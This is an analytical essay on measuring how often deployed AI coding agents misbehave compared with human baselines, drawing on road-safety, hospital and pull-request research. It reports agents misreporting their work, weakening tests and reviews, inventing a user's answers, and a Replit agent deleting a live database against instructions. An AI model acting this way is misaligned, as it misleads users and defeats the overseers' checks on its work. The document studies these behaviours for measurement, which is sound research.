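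Other tests have gone better. *Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter from the research programme behind SHRP 2, used 117 trips by 43 drivers along 2.3 miles of US-23, a freeway near Ann Arbor, Michigan. For each trip, the researchers took the shortest time in which the car would have crossed the edge of the road. None of the cars left the road, but the curve fitted to these times implied that one in about 2 million trips would. With 65,755 vehicles a day, that comes to 12 road departures a year. The police recorded 1.8 road-departure crashes a year, so about 15% of departures would have ended in a crash. That share is reasonable, as the researchers say, but 5% or 50% might have seemed reasonable too, because nobody had counted the departures.

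Researchers at Purdue University watched traffic for eight hours at 12 junctions in Lafayette, Indiana, and used the gaps between crossing vehicles to predict four years of right-angle collisions. Many of the predictions were compatible with the police counts. The published chart, which goes up to 50 collisions, leaves out one junction for which the model predicted 387.

Crash risk estimates based on near-misses can depend heavily on the choice of model. For *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, a recent study, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues filmed a crossing in central Athens for four hours. Of 2,348 usable encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, 54 came within the threshold of 1.013 seconds. Four statistical models estimated crash risks ranging from 0.006 to 0.069, a more than elevenfold difference.

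Taken literally, even the middle estimate of 0.021 would mean about 50 crashes in four hours. The researchers therefore scaled their results using the crossing's crash record, which averages 0.571 crashes a year. Their preferred model then gives the same figure, which shows that the scaling worked but isn't evidence that near-misses can predict crashes where there is no crash record to scale by.

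*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that, across the wider field, surrogate measures reliably rank situations by severity but do not reliably estimate absolute risk. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers have not agreed on the threshold at which an encounter becomes dangerous.

### Does a relation fitted on people hold for automated cars?

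The ratio of crashes to conflicts depends on the drivers who produced it. In the model of Davis and colleagues, speeds and gaps create a conflict, and the evasive action determines whether it becomes a crash. Two drivers who face identical conflicts can therefore have very different numbers of crashes.

The researchers illustrate this with five pairs of cars on Interstate 94, none of which collided. For each pair, they compared how hard the driver behind had needed to brake with how hard people braked in surprise tests. Four pairs had almost no chance of a crash. In the fifth, the driver needed to brake at 5.2 m/s² and braked at about 5.3. Someone who braked like the people in the tests would have had a 14% chance of braking too gently. By these estimates, an automated car that responded as promptly as the real drivers and reliably braked at 6 m/s² would have stopped in time in all five cases,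 so a prediction based on human braking would overstate its risk.

The error can go in either direction. Suppose that people have 100 conflicts and one crash in a given distance, while an automated car has 50 conflicts. The human ratio predicts half a crash for the car. With the same 50 conflicts, the car would really have 0.05 crashes if it fails to respond in only one conflict in a thousand, but 2.5 if its sensors miss the other road user in one conflict in 20.

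An automated car that always leaves a long gap will have few low values of time to collision, and those few may come from unusual failures rather than the ordinary misjudgements common in human data. A curve fitted to people's near-misses may therefore not describe the car's. Hard braking is also ambiguous. A car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there will have a high count without being close to hitting anything, although the driver behind may then hit it.

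When an automated car brakes in front of a human driver, the human still has to react, so a ratio of near-misses to crashes based on human drivers may carry over better in this kind of conflict. The ratio still depends on how suddenly the automated car stops.

The safest course is to estimate the ratio of near-misses to crashes from the automated car's own near-misses and check it against that car's own crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents by the end of 2024, which may be enough to test whether near-misses predict minor collisions. There are far too few deaths to do the same for fatal crashes, and a software update that changes how the car brakes could change the ratio again.

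## What records exist of people doing the work AI agents now do?

Computer work has no well-known equivalent of the SHRP 2 recordings, so researchers who want a human baseline for AI agents mostly have to use records that people's work leaves behind. There are several kinds of these records, and each provides different data on events and exposure.

| Record | Possible event | Exposure | What it misses |
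|---|---|---|---|
| Code history | A change that someone later reverses | Changes accepted | Mistakes that the programmer fixed before sharing the code |
| Issue tracker | A reported bug that someone traces to a change | Changes released | Bugs that nobody reports |
| Access log | Opening or deleting a file without authorisation | Files opened, or hours logged in | Permission given in conversation |
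| Customer-service records | A refund that breaks company policy | Conversations | Wrong answers that customers believe |
| Freelance projects | Work that the client rejects | Projects delivered | How the freelancer did the work |

Code histories are the easiest records to obtain, because many projects publish theirs, and some go back decades. They show what a programmer changed but not how the programmer worked. If someone writes that all the tests pass, the history usually can't show whether that person ran them, so it's hard to measure how often people make this claim without running the tests. Transluce's study of coding agents lacked this sort of human rate. Issue trackers, where users and developers report problems, also have gaps, and their labels are unreliable. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier research that found a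 third of bug reports were misclassified.

Access logs are the closest equivalent to a camera in a car, because they record what people do whether or not anyone notices a problem. But employers hold these logs and have little reason to share them. Customer-service transcripts are useful because a person and an AI agent answering the same enquiry leave the same kind of record.

Freelance marketplaces record a brief and a price for each job. Anthropic used a public dataset of job postings to estimate what its coding agent's work would cost, and the estimated value of the average session rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. These prices could help researchers match human and agent tasks, but a job posting doesn't show how well anyone did the job.

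### Human and agent pull requests

The closest existing comparison uses code histories from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Most of the studies start from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests, which the dataset's creators identified from the agents' own accounts, from labels and from other traces in the record. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Merged, Not Measured* that a later version has 2.7 million.

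Detailed comparisons mostly use a smaller set of 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects and a sample of 6,618 pull requests by people. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the agent set, so a rate pooled across agents mostly reflects Codex. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have changed a good deal since then.

Pull requests labelled as human work can include undisclosed agent work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Among pull requests that involved an agent, it separated 10,779 that disclosed this from 27,842 "silent" ones that did not. If the silent ones had been counted as human work, they would have made up 12% of the apparent human group.

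Even a pull request that a person wrote may have had an AI reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers projects that receive pull requests from both people and agents. Among the human pull requests with a recorded review, 53% had reviews only from agents and 25% had reviews only from people. Bugs that an AI reviewer catches are missing from the human record.

### Acceptance depends on who is asking

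*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that projects accepted, or merged, 76.8% of pull requests from agents and 82.8% of those from people.

But the two groups were doing different work. New features made up 43% of the agents' pull requests and 28% of people's. After features and bug fixes, the agents' most common tasks were documentation and tests, while people's were routine maintenance and changes to the way the software is built. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher acceptance for documentation across agents. Codex's acceptance rate averaged 83% across all task types and was 92% for documentation. The agents' larger share of documentation therefore raises their overall acceptance rate, and a fair comparison would have to standardise by task, as Waymo's does by city.

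Differences between projects can reverse a comparison between agents and people. In the study of configuration files, projects merged 87% of the silent agents' pull requests and 79% of people's. Within the same project, after adjusting for size, tool and month, the silent agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's.

Acceptance also depends on the submitter's standing. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to the outcome for both people and agents. Qi and colleagues describe how an agent called Devin proposed deleting two lines from a project. No one approved the change, and Devin closed the request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it in seven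 minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

In the five projects that Qi and colleagues studied most closely, 41% of agent pull requests and 80% of human ones were merged. Among pull requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were almost identical, at 95% and 96%. Many human authors had permission to merge their own work, and often did so without anyone's approval. Qi and colleagues therefore counted only merges by someone other than the author, which gave merge rates of 39% for agents and 35% for people.

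That makes the two groups look level, but it counts every pull request that a person merged on their own behalf as if the project had not accepted it. If those pull requests are left out, other people merged about 64% of the remaining human pull requests and 40% of the agents'. The gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 24. The remaining gap may partly reflect differences in quality and partly distrust of agents, but acceptance rates alone can't separate the two.

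### Reversals and defects

What happens to code after a merge is better evidence of its quality than the merge itself. *Not All Agents Are Equal* followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commits (recorded changes) whose messages suggested that a developer was undoing earlier work.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Share reversed | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.53 |
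| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.91 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 0.99 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.09 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.26 |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Even these differences may come from the projects rather than the quality of the code. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, and those projects contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. At least 8,000 of Codex's must therefore come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample.

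The count also includes any reversal in the file that the pull request changed most, even if the reversal undid a different change. A pull request that changes a frequently edited file is therefore more likely to count as reversed, whoever wrote it.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted a narrower event, a later pull request that fixed a specific merged change within 30 days. Candidates were pull requests labelled as fixes that altered at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each candidate corrected the earlier change, and a human reviewer agreed with 90% of a sample of the fixes it identified. Among the agents' merged changes, 20.9% had a candidate fix, but only 3.68% (74 of 2,012) had a confirmed one. For people, the confirmed rate was 2.34% (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times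 as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Part of this difference may come from how Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes. They took candidate fixes from the same collection as the original changes, and that collection includes only a small sample of human pull requests. The 489 Python projects in another study had more than 200,000 closed pull requests that didn't come from the five agents, over 30 times as many as the human sample. Any fix a person made outside the sample would go uncounted. People wrote 89% of the confirmed fixes to human changes but only 27% of those to agents' changes, so the missing fixes probably lower the rate for human changes more than the rate for agents' changes.

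*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from AI agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' pull requests were associated with changes that later caused bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such findings depend on the method. They tracked 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests and recorded when someone next modified each line. When they treated every line as independent, they found that developers modified Devin's code significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That fell to 3 when they accounted for the clustering problem described earlier, since lines in the same project tend to change together.

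They also asked why people modified the code. After correcting for the errors of the language models that classified the changes, they estimated that defect fixes made up 24.0% of modifications to code from closely supervised agents, 24.4% for code from Devin and 23.6% for code written by people. A simpler keyword-based method had suggested a difference between Devin's code and people's.

The evidence doesn't show that code from these agents was generally more or less defective than people's. Agents often differ more from each other than from people, and which group looks better can depend on the event being measured.

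### How much do ordinary records miss?

Code histories and issue trackers include a defect only if somebody found it. Research in hospitals gives a sense of how many errors such records can miss. In 2002, Flynn and colleagues compared three ways of detecting medication errors at 36 hospitals and nursing facilities in the United States. Observers watched nurses give medicine, while other staff reviewed patients' charts and incident reports. A research pharmacist confirmed 457 errors in 2,556 doses.

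| Method | Errors found | Share of confirmed errors | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 66% | 11.7% |
| Chart review | 17 | 4% | 0.7% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Hospital staff made errors in more than one in six doses, but incident reports recorded only about one error per 2,500 doses. The reports missed more than 99% of errors, a far larger share than police records miss of crashes. If a dispensing machine made one error in 100 doses and logged them all, its error rate would look 25 times as high as the staff's when judged against those reports, although it would really be about an eighteenth of theirs.

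Even with direct observation, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. *Personalised, predictive and preventive medication process in hospitals* summarises a companion study by the same team, which found errors in 605 of 3,216 doses, or 19%. Wrong-time doses made up 43% of the errors, and excluding them would lower the rate to about 11%. The researchers chose the 36 institutions at random, but 26 declined to take part and had to be replaced. If those that declined were more worried about what observers would find, the measured rate is too low.

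The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) attributes low reporting to time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of obvious benefit to the person reporting. It notes that hospitals received more reports when they stopped punishing staff for errors, but still far fewer than the number of errors. Airlines make a similar promise not to punish the pilots they observe.

Office workers would have good reason to want the same promise. Recordings of their screens would also capture private messages, passwords and customers' data, and employees may not feel free to refuse an employer's request. Researchers could reduce the risk by keeping the recordings themselves and giving the employer only totals, but employers might still worry that the totals could be used against them in court.

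### Who will still work without AI?

Recordings of people at work are of little use as a baseline for unaided work if those people now use AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in its experiments on programmers' productivity. Developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

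METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both intervals include no effect. METR regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they chose:

- More developers than before said that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep participants.
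- Between 30% and 50% of participants said that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably mattered too. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than its figures show, because the experiment missed many of the tasks and developers that AI helps most.

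METR was measuring speed, but the same selection would distort a baseline of errors or misconduct. Suppose that half of a programmer's tasks are tedious, and that unaided programmers skip a required check in 4% of tedious tasks and 1% of the others. The true rate is 2.5%. If programmers hold back half of the tedious tasks, the measured rate is:

(0.25 × 4% + 0.50 × 1%) ÷ 0.75 = 2%

People would look more careful than they are, and an agent that skipped the check in 2.5% of the same tasks would look worse than people even though it was no different. Random assignment wouldn't correct this, because programmers decide which tasks to hold back before any are assigned.

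### Three ways to keep a human baseline

The share of work that people do without AI is falling quickly. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents were used in 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 software projects by February 2026. Anthropic reported in June that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures leave out people who copy answers from a chatbot, because code histories rarely show this.

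**Older records** are the easiest place to find work done without AI help. Code that predates GitHub's mid-2021 preview of its Copilot assistant was almost certainly written without help from modern language models. Anyone can still download public code histories from that time, although companies may have deleted their access logs. But programming tools, automated tests and the kinds of software people write have changed since then, so a difference between old human work and new agent work may partly reflect those changes.

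Definitions can also differ between old and new studies. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research from before coding agents in which developers fixed 55.7% of their own bugs of one simple kind. In their own data, the same agent that made a faulty change wrote 69.6% of the fixes. The higher figure doesn't show that agents are more diligent, because "the same agent" means any copy of Codex or Devin, whoever was using it, while the older figure counts only bugs fixed by the individual who introduced them. If people are also counted as a single group, they wrote 89% of the fixes to human changes.

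**Assisted workers** are the easiest group to observe now, and they are the right comparison for a company deciding whether to let an agent work alone instead of alongside an employee. However, their error rate includes some of the agent's errors. Suppose unaided people make one serious mistake in 1,000 tasks and an agent makes three. If workers give the agent half of their tasks and don't check the results, the workers' rate becomes two per 1,000. The agent's error rate is then 1.5 times the baseline instead of 3 times, although neither the agent nor the people have improved. The baseline also changes whenever a new model is released, so researchers would have to measure it repeatedly and record which tools people used.

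**Paid unaided work** gives researchers the most control and costs the most. If people delete a file without authorisation once in 1,000 tasks, researchers would need about 10,000 tasks to see ten such deletions. At two hours a task, that would cost $1 million at METR's lower rate of pay and $3 million at the higher one, not counting the cost of reviewing the recordings. METR's second experiment covered just over 800 tasks, about half of them presumably without AI.

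Higher pay would persuade more people to take part, which is why METR is considering short, intensive experiments. Each developer could also be assigned to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects it to make the selection of developers worse. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing easy ones, but they would turn ordinary work into a test. People who normally use AI may also be out of practice without it, so their unaided error rate could be higher than it was a few years ago.

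## How often do deployed AI agents misbehave?

The log of a coding session contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it then told the user, so a researcher can compare the agent's claims with its actions. Transluce made this comparison across about 8,600 sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. More than half were public sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected from open-source developers. The rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

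The study measured overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means presenting the work to the user as better than the record supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review, test or other check on the work without the user's permission.

### How a model judged the sessions

Each behaviour had a rubric with a definition, a step-by-step procedure and worked examples. A language model, Claude Fable, drafted the rubric from the researchers' description and some example sessions, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where necessary. A second model, Claude Opus 5, then read each session and recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe.

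Under the overselling rubric, an agent oversells if its messages alone would mislead a reasonable user and it could easily have given an accurate account. The judge lists the agent's claims, looks for the evidence behind each one and discards any claim whose gap in evidence the agent had pointed out. Overselling counts even if the agent didn't mean to deceive or later corrected itself.

For monitor evasion, the judge first looks for a check that applies to the work. If there is none, the behaviour is absent by definition. Otherwise, the judge decides whether the agent reduced the scrutiny its work received and whether the user had knowingly allowed it. Weakening a check counts even if the agent told the user about it, but repairing the code so that a failing test passes doesn't.

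A case is severe if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Consequences:** for example, unreviewed code reached a live service, the change was hard to undo, or a false report hid a leak of users' data.
- **Flagrancy:** the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, or the record contained evidence of bad intent.

Honest mistakes don't count as severe, and the judge treats unclear cases as not severe. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of planning questions, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned 16 blank replies. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had written and deployed the link, so it had some reason to expect the link to be there.

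The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases that the judge rated severe, and compared its decisions with a small hand-labelled set. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, argue as strongly as possible that each severe event had not happened and decide whether to overturn the judge's decision. They read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

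This second check could remove false alarms but not find missed cases, so the severe rates are more likely to be too low than too high. The milder cases had no such check. The study doesn't report the judge's sensitivity or specificity, which are needed to correct for detector error.

### Public sessions and Transluce's own

| Behaviour | Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Present at any severity | Severe |
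|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | Public | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling | Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | Public | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Agents oversold their work in about a third of the public sessions, but only about one in 20 of those cases was severe. Transluce's own sessions had almost no severe cases. A rate rounded to 0.1% means two to five sessions, and 0.0% means at most one.

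The study doesn't establish why the two sources differ so much. People who study misbehaving agents may give clearer instructions, and the tasks, the models and the number of required reviews may differ too. The choice of source could determine whether agents appear to do better or worse than people. If programmers severely oversold their work in 0.5% of comparable stretches, the agents' rate would be 3.6 times the programmers' rate in the public sessions and 0.2 times in Transluce's own.

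### Who supplied the cases?

One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public sessions. Without that user's cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1%. Transluce suggests that this user may have had so many cases because the sessions contained explicit rules for reviewing code, several of which the agents broke.

Many other sessions contained no review, so the agent had nothing to evade. A rate per session therefore makes agents look worse when they work for people who ask for more checks. If only a quarter of the public sessions had an applicable check, for example, the severe evasion rate would be 7.6% of those sessions, compared with 1.9% of all public sessions. Human rates would be affected in the same way, because employees can't break review rules at a company that has none.

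Omissions were harder to detect than false statements. The judge has to establish that the agent should have done something, then search the whole session for any sign that it did. The researchers saw agents that could easily have checked more of their work, but they decided not to measure laziness because they could rarely prove it. Hospital observers can count missed hand-cleaning because they know in advance which occasions require it. Coding sessions have no list of required actions unless the user or the project supplies one.

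Some cases were also ambiguous from the record. The judge didn't always have the full code, so it sometimes couldn't assess how much a skipped test mattered. Some users carried on after an agent skipped the usual process, perhaps because they found the shortcut convenient.

About 78% of the public sessions used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the overall rates mostly describe that model. Overselling ranged from 17% of sessions with Opus 4.7 (only 46 sessions) to 62% with Haiku 4.5 (only 37). The models also worked for different users on different tasks, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, only one system answered each prompt. A fair ranking would require giving every model the same tasks. All the models in this breakdown are older than the one that judged them.

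### Counting only what users object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used a narrower definition, counting a problem only if the user corrected the agent or complained. A language model found 29,896 possible problems in 20,574 sessions, which included most of the *SWE-chat* data. The same model then checked each one against the quoted evidence and rejected 46%, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. Without the second pass, the count would have been nearly twice as high, largely because of problems that the conversations didn't support.

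In 38% of the remaining cases the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 23% it misreported its own work. In about 90% of these cases, the user lost only effort or trust. Eleven cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions.

The study's figures imply about 18 cases of misreporting per 100 sessions, while Transluce found overselling in 35 of every 100 public sessions. The two studies used different models as judges and only some of the same sessions, but some of the gap probably comes from users who didn't notice a false claim or didn't bother to object. A count of complaints misses these cases, just as a count of police reports misses unreported crimes.

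Problems also clustered within projects, so the sessions were not independent. After a session with at least one problem, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of having one too, compared with 34% after a session without any.

### Sessions, actions, hours, tasks or opportunities

Both studies can report a rate per session because each log has a beginning and an end. The other available units each have a drawback.

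| Unit of exposure | What the rate measures | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Session | How often a stretch of work includes an event | Some sessions have one request and others have dozens |
| Action | How often a single command or edit is an event | Splitting the same work into more steps lowers the rate |
| Hour | How many events occur in an hour of work | Agents work at a different speed from people, and several can run at once |
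| Task | How many events come with a finished piece of work | Tasks differ in size |
| Opportunity | How often misbehaviour occurs when it is possible | Someone has to find the opportunities in which nothing went wrong |

*SWE-chat* shows how much these units differ in size. It contains 6,000 sessions, more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 agent actions, or about 10 prompts and 59 actions per session. At these averages, if every session with severe monitor evasion contained one such act, Transluce's rate of 1.9 per 100 sessions would be about 1.8 per 1,000 prompts or 3.2 per 10,000 actions.

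Changing the unit also changes comparisons between agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agents built into a code editor had 0.132 problems per user message, while agents that people ran from a command line had 0.051, a ratio of 2.6. The study's tables imply about 0.85 problems per session for the editor agents and 0.68 for the command-line agents, a ratio of only 1.25, because command-line sessions tend to be longer.

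A ranking can reverse depending on whether misbehaviour is counted per task or per hour. In a hypothetical comparison, an agent and a group of programmers each complete 1,000 tasks, which take the agent 250 hours and the programmers 2,000. The agent skips 10 of its 500 required reviews, and the programmers skip 20 of their 1,000. The agent therefore skips half as many reviews per task as the programmers but four times as many per hour, and both skip 2% of the reviews required.

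| Rate of skipped reviews | Agent | Programmers | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Per 100 hours | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Per 100 required reviews | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The agent skipped reviews half as often as the programmers per task, four times as often per hour, and equally often per required review. A company can use the rate per task to estimate how many skipped reviews to expect from a given amount of work. The rate per required review is better for comparing conduct, because the agent's tasks required fewer reviews.

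Hours are the least suitable unit for comparing agents with people, because an hour of one person's attention can cover many hours of agent work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

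More users are also giving agents long tasks. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise between the start and middle of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. If a longer task gives an agent more chances to misbehave, its rate of misbehaviour per task could rise even if it were no more likely to misbehave at each chance.

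Measuring misbehaviour per opportunity avoids these problems, but opportunities take a lot of work to count, and their number can depend on the agent's conduct. An agent that uses a copy of a database whenever one would do has fewer opportunities to damage the live one. A rate per opportunity would not reflect this caution, just as a rate per encounter does not reflect a driver's caution in keeping a long gap.

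### Why incident collections give no rates

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The case is well known, but nobody has published how many times agents had access to a live database and left it alone.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of such events and of weaknesses demonstrated by researchers. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Each record includes a supporting quotation and separates harm that occurred from harm that was only shown to be possible.

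| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but this share depends almost entirely on the mix of records. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations without harm, it would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

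The collection also depends heavily on a few large sources. In 336 records, an agent based on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. One security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Removing that site raises the share to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Comparing systems by autonomy is just as unreliable. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those about assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to autonomy, because the types of record differed sharply between the groups. They also say the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates, because it doesn't count the agents in use or the tasks those agents completed.

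The registry can still show what tests leave out. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security test, involve one. A human baseline for ordinary mistakes would be most relevant to those 92 failures.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why the number of records can't stand in for a rate. In simplified form:

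recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If the number of records doubles, any of the three could have doubled. The researchers propose stating four things before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event is counted, and over what period.

The number of records in an incident database can differ greatly from the number of events. As a test, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many chatbot conversations had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A public incident database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 records described large numbers of people, so those 12 records represented an estimated total of about 10,000 to 110,000 cases.

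### Dividing incidents by usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the trend in advanced AI incidents relative to usage, a measure like deaths per vehicle mile, without knowing the rate itself. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, set each to 1 in 2023, and divided the first by the second.

The incident index averages four series: public incident reports, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of illegal content. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

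3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.20

By this measure, incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years, while incidents themselves nearly quadrupled.

The direction of the trend is much more certain than its size. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio for 45 combinations that left out one or two of the series, and it fell in all but one, which had almost no data for 2023. Dividing public incident reports by companies' spending gives a 91% fall from 2023 to 2025. Dividing OpenAI's own disclosures by the number of messages to ChatGPT gives a 12% fall, but covers only 2024 to 2025.

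These checks can't correct a bias that many of the series share, or a change in the share of incidents that get recorded. If public reports captured half of all incidents in 2023 and a tenth in 2025, the ratio of reports to usage would fall by 80% with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI has become more routine. The companies' disclosures may have the opposite bias, since a company that looks harder for misuse bans more accounts. Some of those bans prevented harm, so the incident index mixes near-misses with real damage.

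Trout and colleagues conclude that usage is growing faster than incidents, but they reject stronger claims. Three yearly values are too few for a statistical test, and failures inside companies mostly stay private. The index also doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the severity of losses. Most of its usage data come from consumers using chatbots, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular. It also can't be divided by a human rate, because it is scaled to start at 1 rather than expressed as events per task or per hour.

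### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's November 2026 report, also called *Research acceleration*, has a clearer denominator, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents. It estimates how often agents complete them. Failing at a task isn't misconduct, but the estimate comes from ordinary work instead of a test.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

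*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the last figure as a 75% failure rate. If that figure counts only tasks completed without help, as the other figures do, the 75% would include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

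Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates don't apply to all research tasks of the same length. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are routine, with a 70% success rate, and 40 are difficult, with a 20% success rate. An agent given all of them would complete 50%. If researchers handed over 50 of the routine tasks and 10 of the difficult ones, it would complete:

(50 × 70% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 60 ≈ 62%

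The tasks researchers choose to delegate also change over time. As researchers learn what agents do well, the success rate could rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers give better agents harder work, the rate could understate the improvement. OpenAI said in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

In the September report, a program classified the outcomes, and the company counted only tasks whose outcome it could find. If the November figures exclude uncertain cases in the same way, the reported success rate could differ substantially from the true one. For example, if 100 tasks produced 40 successes, 47 failures and 13 uncertain outcomes, excluding the uncertain ones would give a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

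### Does any study score people in the same way?

None of these field studies scored people and agents with the same rubric. Transluce and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* evaluated only what agents did, the registry records only events involving AI, and OpenAI's success rates have no human counterpart. People don't always finish two-to-four-hour research tasks either, and without knowing how often they do, we can't tell how far the 46% success rate falls short of theirs. The pull-request studies do apply the same rules to people and agents, but mainly to the finished code and what happened to it afterwards.

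Researchers could apply parts of Transluce's rubrics to a programmer's work if they had a record of the programmer's commands and messages. They could then check whether a programmer who reported that the tests passed had run them. The severity rating would be harder to apply to people because it can depend on an agent's written reasoning. An agent's log may show that it knew a claim was false, whereas a programmer who knew the same thing would rarely have written it down. Using the rubric unchanged would therefore probably produce fewer severe ratings for people, even if they behaved exactly as the agents did.

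## What would count as a near-miss for an AI agent?

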